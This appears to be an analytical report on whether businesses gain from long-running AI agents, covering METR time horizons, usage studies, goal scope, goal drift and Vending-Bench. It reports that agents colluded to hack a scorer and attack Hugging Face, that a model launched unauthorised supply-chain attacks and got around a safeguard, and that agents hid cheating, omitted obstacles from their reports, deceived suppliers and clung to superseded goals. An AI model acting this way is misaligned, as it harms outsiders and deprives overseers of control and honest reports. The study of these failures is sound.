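Each time an agent stops, someone has to read what it has done and decide what happens next. Suppose this takes an engineer five minutes. If each agent needs a check every half hour, six agents take up all of the engineer's time. If each needs a check every two hours, they take up a quarter of it. Longer runs also let work continue overnight, whereas an agent that stops to ask a question at 6 p.m. may do nothing until morning.

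OpenAI's researchers already work somewhat like this. In November 2026 the company published figures on how its own staff use agents, reported by the news site Infobae in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Two-thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest times. The average researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. This shows strong demand for unattended work, but not necessarily for long-term planning, because a researcher could reach 5.7 days by running many agents on short, separate jobs.

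### Why long tasks go wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares's point about a row of obstacles also holds for ordinary mistakes. If an agent does each step correctly with probability p, and any mistake ruins the job, then

chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. The number of steps an agent can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, which gives 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles that number.

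This fits METR's observation in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to have the skills for single steps but struggled to string longer sequences together.

The formula gives too low a success rate for an agent that notices and fixes its mistakes. If the agent fixes nine out of ten, its effective reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, without any further planning ahead. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A model that completes longer tasks than its predecessor may therefore have improved more in reliability and adaptability than in planning depth.

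The formula also treats errors as random, which is only partly true. METR's example is GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Because errors are only partly random, a buyer can use a short trial to find out which jobs an agent does reliably.

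### What a time horizon means for a buyer

METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks as fast as they can, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the time people took. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (L / H)^b)

where L is the length of the task, H is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose H is eight hours and b is 1. The model then has a 50% chance on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a two-hour task. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes.

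METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%. Measuring the 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

In 2025, METR's paper put the 50% horizon of the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, reached nearly five hours. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the 80% horizon on METR's chart had reached four hours by early 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview.

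The success rate a buyer needs depends largely on the cost of checking. If a person takes over whenever the agent fails, and the check catches every failure, using the agent saves money when

chance of success > (cost of an attempt and its check) / (cost of a person doing the job)

If a programming job costs £400 without an agent, and having an agent attempt it and checking the result costs £50, the agent is worth trying if it succeeds more than 12.5% of the time. If it succeeds half the time, the average cost falls from £400 to £250. The same agent would be a poor choice for bank payments, because a check may miss a fraudulent invoice and the company may never get the money back.

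### Doubts about the longest horizons

METR's highest figures are its least certain. The larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January still had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Since May, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she didn't take the number literally. METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and it had more often guessed how long the very long ones would take people.

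Equal percentage increases in the horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, but that difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

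The overall trend seems more reliable than any single time horizon. The LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the results depended on uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

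For a business, the choice of tasks may matter more than the statistics. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR compares the people who do them to new hires or freelancers with little background knowledge. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and they also did substantially worse when METR scored the work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's newest results, dated 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Progress remained exponential on some abilities, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement.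 When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Choosing a worthwhile test requires judging what researchers will need to know later, and success at debugging doesn't show that a model can do that.

### What happens to real assignments

Figures from inside AI companies avoid some of these problems because employees choose the tasks for their own purposes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November report on its own researchers, estimates how often agents completed assignments without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

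The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor model training, 35% of those to launch a training run and 25% of those to write code for systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents still needed close supervision, because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

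Naam uses the same data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that, at 80% success, agents handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons that people extrapolate from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, which narrowed the gap. But part of the gap comes from the way METR measures tasks. An expert who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so a company's records would show a much shorter time for the same work. Naam accepts this, but the gap he finds is larger than tenfold.

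### How long people let agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes in detail how AI agents run unattended. The researchers analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, they timed each turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

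The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and the median had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people went from holiday hobby projects back to more narrowly defined work.

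The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so the researchers think users' growing trust and ambition also contributed, as did improvements to the product. Jellyfish later saw more of an effect from a new model. The longest turns with Claude Opus 4.7 spiked above 150 minutes soon after its release, but they settled near 90, within the previous model's range of 70 to 100 minutes.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they had switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in, which saves time on approvals. However, Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may only reflect people getting round to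 changing the settings.

Claude most often stopped to let the user choose between approaches (35% of stops). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Decisions about the plan therefore account for many of the breaks in a long run.

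Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its own staff's use of Claude Code provides some support for this. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that it isn't directly comparable with a turn of about 42 minutes. METR's estimate is based on how long the tasks would take a person, and it comes from a setting with no human interruptions or real consequences.

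The unused autonomy may mean that customers don't yet trust the agent enough, or that most of their jobs are short. The data can't show which explanation is right, and the answer matters a good deal to a company deciding whether to sell deeper planning.

Software accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on the public API, and no other field had more than a few per cent. The researchers sampled individual tool calls, which gives extra weight to work that needs many calls, such as coding. But they also point out that people can test code by running it, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Demand for long runs may therefore grow more slowly in accounts departments than it did among programmers.

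### Who makes the plan

A second Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looks at who decides what in Claude Code sessions. It used a model to classify decisions in about 400,000 sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, while execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

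On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. A typical prompt led to about ten actions by Claude, and some led to more than 100. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users kept control of execution, and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions.

These numbers are the closest available evidence on planning depth, but they don't measure it directly. Claude may have planned ten actions in advance, or chosen each one after seeing the result of the last, as the model in Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment may have done. Execution can also involve a lot of planning, as when a programmer works out which of 20 files to change first.

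A user's plan can replace some of the agent's planning. In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert on the task, each prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. One sign of expertise was how precisely people gave directions. An accountant who knows which reconciliation rules a program must enforce can give Claude a longer job, because Claude has less left to decide.

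Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average value rose by 27% over the seven months, and the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Customers kept most decisions about the work's direction even as its value rose. The price estimates are coarse, and the study leaves out non-interactive use, where an agent runs without a user at the keyboard, which is a substantial share of activity and probably includes many of the longest runs.

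### What users would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI has published unusually direct evidence of how much some users value agents. At the prices it charges customers, the median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day in October 2026, or about $50,000 over 21 working days. At the 90th percentile, it was $23,000 a day. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. In answer to separate questions, the median researcher would trade 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff.

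These answers show that people who build AI value the agents, but the answers are a poor guide to what other companies would pay. The researchers weren't spending their own money, and the loss of 40% of their colleagues was hypothetical. OpenAI also sells coding agents, so it benefits if people think they are worth a lot.

The figures cover everything the agents did, from quick questions to day-long projects, so they don't separate out the price of planning depth. Infobae describes a small poll with the same limitation, in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024.

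Jellyfish Research found that the longest 0.1% of turns produced about 11 times as many merged pull requests (code changes that a team accepts) as turns in the shortest 90%. But those long turns lasted at least 94 minutes, while a typical session lasted one minute, so they did not necessarily produce more per minute. Some spent much of that time waiting, and an agent can also drift from its task during a long run.

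### Which jobs need deeper plans

Deeper planning is most useful when an early step limits what can be done later and is hard to undo. METR's debugging example is partly like this, because a careless fix can make the next fault harder to find. Deeper planning helps less when a job divides into independent pieces, even if they take many hours in total.

OpenAI's success rates roughly fit this distinction. Monitoring a training run can last for days, but the agent mostly has to check the latest readings, compare them with what it expected and report anything odd. Code for running a finished model has many parts that affect one another, so speeding up one part may slow down another. Working on that code is also harder for reasons unrelated to planning, so the lower success rate doesn't prove that agents plan too little.

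The furniture company needs only short plans to match invoices, chase suppliers and watch for replies. Choosing which bills to pay before wages are due on Friday requires planning a few days ahead, which ordinary code could do from a list of balances and due dates.

Moving the accounts to new software is different because the order and timing of the steps matter. If the agent closes the old system before transferring the unpaid orders, staff may have to re-enter them by hand, and if it switches over in the last week of the month, wages may be late. The company would benefit from an agent that plans the whole sequence before it starts. The company could instead pay a consultant to write the sequence and have the agent carry out one stage at a time, which is close to how most people already use Claude Code. The choice depends on what the consultant charges, and the company may need to make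 it only once every ten years.

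## Whether useful work needs far-reaching goals

Moving the furniture company's accounts to new software may take weeks and a lot of planning, but the goal is small. The agent is finished once the new system holds every account and unpaid order. An agent told to make the company as profitable as possible would never finish, and almost anything could become part of its job, including suppliers, wages and the plans of rival firms.

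The argument about power-seeking concerns a system that pursues a large outcome by any means. Such a system combines two traits, goal scale and choice by results, which can occur separately. A pension trustee plans decades ahead but follows strict investment rules, while someone who cheats in a pub quiz breaks the rules to win a small prize that evening.

### Narrow goals and open-ended goals

A narrow goal tells the agent when to stop and what it may affect. An open-ended goal does neither, and many ordinary instructions fall somewhere in between:

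| Instruction | When the job ends | What the agent may affect |
|---|---|---|
| Pay this month's matched invoices | When it has paid the last one | One bank account |
| Move this program to a new language | When the new version passes the old version's tests | The program's files |
| Cut delivery costs by 10% by June | At 10%, or in June | Unclear: couriers, prices, packaging |
| Make the company as profitable as possible | Never | Anything |

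The length of a job makes little difference to how far-reaching its goal is. Migrating a large program might take a skilled team a year, but it is a narrower goal than cutting delivery costs, which an agent could do in an afternoon by cancelling every delivery outside the county.

### What a short-term goal rules out

Grace argues that a system has reason to seize resources on a huge scale only if it cares enough about the distant future. For example, someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't use that time to gather resources for improving their chess.

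The strength of this point depends on how quickly a system's concern for the future fades. Suppose it values each year's results at a fraction γ of the previous year's, and that gathering resources costs C now and brings a benefit B after t years. Gathering them is worthwhile only if

γᵗ × B > C

A benefit that takes ten years to arrive has to be more than 1,000 times as large as the initial loss to outweigh it if γ is 0.5, but only about 1.7 times as large if γ is 0.95.

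This rules out slow schemes but not quick ones. A chess player willing to cheat could look up the best move on a phone in seconds, and an agent with a Friday deadline might take a similar shortcut on Thursday.

Grace also doubts that companies have much economic reason to train AI with very long-term goals. People often have goals that are years away, but rarely a hundred years away. She accepts that training on fairly short-term goals might still produce a system with very long-term ones, but thinks this is unclear.

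### Whether small goals grow

Ngo takes that possibility seriously. Humans evolved in a fairly limited environment, but many now spend their lives trying to influence the whole world through science, business or politics. Some hope to have an effect centuries after their deaths, though evolution never significantly favoured people who cared about that.

He expects a system's goals to be made up of concepts it has learned, and to broaden as those concepts do. If training always rewarded a system for accumulating resources, it might learn the goal of amassing as many as possible. Systems that trained against one another in a small game might keep the goal of winning when they operated on a much larger scale.

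Ngo points out a weakness in the comparison with people. Evolution also gave them a direct drive for power, so it's hard to tell how much of their ambition comes from reasoning about distant goals. Humanity spread across the world without anyone planning centuries ahead, because many individuals each extended their influence a little. An AI system without a direct drive for power might never develop similar ambitions. Ngo's account also allows goals that refer to rules, so a system that learned "do what the user asked and no more" on small tasks might apply that rule to large ones.

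In an online exchange with Ngo, another AI safety researcher asked whether a system that makes good predictions over periods of one, ten and 100 minutes would also do so over 1,000 minutes. The researcher saw many plausible ways for abilities to extend to longer periods, and feared that goals would extend too. For example, there is no sharp break between the goal of earning money this month and that of earning it over many years. Still, the researcher said such questions were wide open and should be answered by experiment.

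### Jobs that seem to need an open-ended goal

Most of today's products have narrower goals. OpenAI released two models in November 2026, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers the larger one for customers' "hardest projects". A project normally has an end. Ngo's AI chief executive is an exception, but a chief executive's work includes many projects that a board could approve one at a time.

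Dividing the work this way has a drawback. Grace notes that an agent that knows the final goal can make every choice in a task with that goal in mind, while a tool that does only one part can't. If the furniture company asks only for cheaper deliveries, the agent may pick a courier that scratches the tables. The company could avoid this by explaining that it wants customers to order again. The agent would then use the long-term aim as information, without being responsible for sales in ten years' time.

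A bigger problem is that people may not set new goals fast enough. Grace expects agents to have the clearest advantage over people using tools when the work involves rapid interaction with humans or strategic situations that change quickly. The delay matters more when goals go out of date sooner.

**Example – Setting delivery charges**

An agent sets the furniture company's delivery charges. Every n weeks, a manager gives it a new target and a list of things it must not change. Each review costs £600 in staff time. The target is right for the first week, but fuel prices and rivals' charges then change, so the company loses £100 in the second week, £200 in the third and so on.

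average cost per week = 600/n + 50(n − 1)

Reviews cost £600 a week if they happen weekly or every 12 weeks, and £300 a week if they happen every three or four weeks. An agent with an open-ended goal of maximising profit from deliveries could save at most that £300. If it also caused one extra £50,000 accident every three years, that would cost about £320 a week, and the company would be better off with the reviews.

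These figures are invented. The open-ended agent would be favoured if charges had to change every few minutes, because the company would then need to give the agent a standing goal, though the company could still set a price range and an end date.

Grace adds that people don't understand AI systems well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. A buyer therefore has to allow for the risk of an accident even with an agent that would have behaved well. This gives companies another reason to prefer people using less goal-directed tools over agents where trust matters and the difference in performance is small.

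### A small goal and a large attack

Agents with small goals can still take large actions, which makes bounded goals a much weaker safeguard. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, describes the attack.

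The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness, and the instructions said that using any other approach would count as failure. But ExploitGym estimates that about 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into through the specified weakness.

Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They worked together to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main goal was to find out how the scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was secondary.

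The agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board at the time quickly joined in anyway. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

The agents' behavior in this account can be explained without a far-reaching goal. Wanting to pass a test gave them no obvious reason to want money or influence next year. But they cared strongly about the result, some had budgets large enough to run for days, and no permitted action would get them past the obstacle. A system with small goals can evidently do serious harm to outsiders if it doesn't also respect limits on its methods.

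The agents' aims may have extended slightly beyond their own scores. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, although the agents recruiting them often chose those with little budget left, which had less to lose. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help "peers". One researcher told them that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this inclination.

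The incident is weaker evidence about products on sale. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI said it never intended for production. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, but without the classifiers that normally block hacking. The investigators also had to rely heavily on Sol to analyse the transcripts, and they warn that its analysis may have been too charitable about the agents' behaviour.

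The furniture company's invoice agent could face a similar choice on a smaller scale. If a delivery record doesn't exist, the agent should leave the invoice unpaid and tell the accounts department. An agent whose only goal was to match invoices might fabricate the missing record.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra for such behaviour before OpenAI released it. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. In a simulated security exercise, UK AISI recorded whether a model completed such an attack against targets outside the exercise. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

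UK AISI then explicitly told Astra that it could attack only certain named systems inside the local test network. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on targets on the simulated internet.

Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

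The increase from 6.3% to 29.2% may reflect the newer model's greater skill at completing attacks rather than a greater willingness to exceed its instructions. Suppose two models each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, but one completed 15% of its attempts and the other 75%. They would complete attacks in 6% and 30% of runs, close to the rates for Sol and Astra.

UK AISI had also turned off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and it says Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation, which could distort the results in either direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is meant to measure. Models that did this a lot respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so tests like these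 may be more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a customer will have trouble.

The instructions matter as well. Another UK AISI exercise compared seven models over 122 runs. The agents had live internet access, and some took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two such actions, and that the instructions didn't explicitly say how agents could use the internet. Willison notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the incidents. He found them "entirely unsurprising" given the open access and the missing safeguards.

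Other incidents affected real organisations. According to Help Net Security, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during Anthropic's security tests, after a configuration error left a test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website for Medicare statistics and accessed non-public files.

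Results look much better for ordinary office and programming work. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the totals as 34 for Astra, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard, and in another it found and used a login credential to read Slack messages. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

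Both results can be right. Most programming tasks have a permitted solution, so an agent that cares about results usually has little reason to look for a forbidden one. Security tests prompt agents to think about breaking in and often block the easy routes. So a company testing how an agent will behave on the company's own work should include some impossible tasks.

### Whether penalties can remove overreach

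Developers may train agents to stay within scope because customers dislike surprises, in which case overreach should become rare. But if training agents to get results produces overreach, it may keep returning as models become more capable.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that overreach can keep a developer from launching a product. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said in late September that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at reporting its work to users. OpenAI was competing intensely with Anthropic for business customers at the time, but it had also just reported several security incidents, so fear of further publicity or of regulators may have mattered as much as customer demand.

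OpenAI also tracks signs of misbehaviour during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or change the training. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that GPT-6 Astra pursued unauthorised actions in two of 500 simulated security challenges, compared with 60 of 499 in an earlier configuration. The drop may not be due to training alone, because a "configuration" could also include the model's instructions or safeguards.

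Some evidence also suggests that rewarding results encourages cheating. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a second-hand summary of a METR report, says that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, and attributes this to reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes rather than honest effort. Nobody has publicly shown that such training caused the July attack. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced it.

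Training can produce a tendency to overreach even while developers penalise it, so the outcome depends partly on how often they catch it. Suppose an agent in training has an impossible task. It scores 1 if it appears to succeed, 0 if it reports that the task can't be done, and −P if the grader catches it cheating. If the grader catches a fraction d of cheats, then

average score from cheating = (1 − d) − d × P

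An agent therefore gains by cheating unless the penalty P is greater than (1 − d)/d, where d is the fraction of cheats the grader catches. If the grader catches half of all cheats, any penalty above 1 is enough. If it catches only 5%, the penalty has to be above 19. The developer can lower this threshold by also rewarding honesty. If an agent scores 0.5 for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, a penalty above 9 is enough at the same 5% detection rate.

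The July agents suggest that penalizing cheating can also teach an agent to hide it instead of stopping. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check their records for signs of cheating, but they kept cheating, and many of them worked on ways to make the records look legitimate.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a report on the model's safety tests. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI advertised documents and spreadsheets that follow the user's directions more closely, which suggests that it expects customers to pay for this. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-6 Astra was the last released model, so the comparison doesn't show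 how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1.

The new models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Both changes make overreach harder to notice. If the invoice agent creates a missing delivery record without mentioning that the original was missing, the accounts department will see only a matched invoice.

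## Whether useful work needs coherence over time

An instruction to leave an invoice unpaid when its delivery record is missing protects the furniture company only while the agent keeps following it. The agent may obey on the first invoice and have stopped by the 200th. Or it may obey all through one run and disobey in the next, though nobody has changed the instructions. People call both of these failures of coherence, and they use the same word for something else again:

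- Coherence within a run: the agent keeps to its assigned aim from the start of a job to the end.
- Coherence between runs: the agent gives consistent results when it does the same job again.
- Coherence across situations: one set of preferences guides the system's choices in settings that have nothing to do with each other.

An accounts department needs an agent that still follows the payment rules at the end of the month, and it needs every copy of the agent to treat the same invoice the same way. It's much less clear why the agent's choices about invoices should fit with any preferences it has about forestry or medicine. An expected-utility maximiser has this broader coherence because it scores everything on one scale.

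### Goal drift during a long run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original aim over time. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told each one either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. In each turn, which represented one quarter, the model checked the news and prices and then traded. Every share suited one aim or the other, so a model's trades showed which aim it was following.

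During the run, the model received complaints from the fund's stakeholders, news of rivals who did well with the opposite strategy, and distracting technical questions. None of these messages directly told it to change its goal. The main score was

goal drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share with pressure

If a model normally put 80% of its budget into the right shares but only 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2.

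The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all now old models. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions called the stated goal the model's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal.

Firm instructions helped less when the job had two stages, in which the model had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its goal almost perfectly even after 64 quarters, when its record held over 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The models were generally better at investing new money correctly than at selling the shares they had bought in the first stage. An invoice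 agent with the same weakness might apply a new payment rule to today's invoices but leave last week's scheduled payments unchanged.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit stage with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most models drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions can't explain much of the effect. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings. Models drifted more when their record contained more of these strings. Agents may therefore drift largely because they continue patterns in their own past behaviour. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

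### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models resist the pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini manage the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted from its goal. A newer model then took over and was shown the full record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally carried on in the wrong direction. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but struggled to get back to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder test, where the record also included a 32-quarter first stage with a different goal,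 only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

This matters to buyers because a harness may pass one model's record to another. If the furniture company replaces a cheap model with a better one halfway through a job, the new model may pick up the old one's habits. It is probably safer to give the new model the instructions and the current state of the accounts without the old conversation.

Some apparent drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when its instructions said that the budget included shares the fund already held. Menon and colleagues also built a second simulation, in which agents had to put insured patients first in an emergency-room queue while messages and patient deaths pushed them to go by medical need. Most newer models recovered from an inherited record much more easily there. The researchers suspect this is because sorting a queue is simpler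 than managing a portfolio, but they ran only five simulations of each kind. A buyer can't assume that an agent that stays on course in one job will do so in another.

An agent can also hold on to its goal too firmly. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profits to emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits. Their behavior was very coherent by the standard of the old instruction, but customers want an agent to follow the new one. Menon and colleagues add that agents with more resistance to drift may be harder to correct.

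Buyers therefore need an agent that keeps following its current instructions, whatever else its record contains. They don't need the kind of persistence that worries Bostrom, in which an agent protects its goal from the people who set it.

### A simulated year in business

The trading simulation is too short and simple to test the best models. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a much longer test from Andon Labs, each model gets $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock and sets prices. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A model goes bankrupt if it can't pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

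A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens. That is hundreds of times as much text as the longest records in the trading simulation.

By late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, at $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and cost $104 per run, compared with $810 for Astra. By one estimate, a good strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance.

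The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, but they are also good at finding low prices, so the final balance measures both coherence and business skill. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 that the older Claude Opus 5 made, and we can't tell from the totals alone whether it was less coherent or just paid more for its stock.

A model can also pursue a goal consistently by dishonest means. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In its notes, xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Such notes help an agent act consistently for months, so these would have helped Grok keep misleading suppliers. The models were all pursuing the goal Andon Labs had given them, which was to make money. A real company would also want its agent to obey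 the law and keep its suppliers' trust, so it needs an agent that respects those limits for as long as it pursues the goal.

*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), 新智元's Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, describes a different problem with Claude Fable 5.2. The model recognised the benchmark and spent the year questioning whether each event was part of a test. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap. It placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th.

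There is less evidence from real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. As of early December 2026, eight of these businesses had made a total of 11 sales, and each had lost between $18 and $503. These losses are weak evidence about the agents' coherence, because new businesses often lose money at first and an agent that pursued a bad idea consistently would lose money too.

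### Different results from the same job

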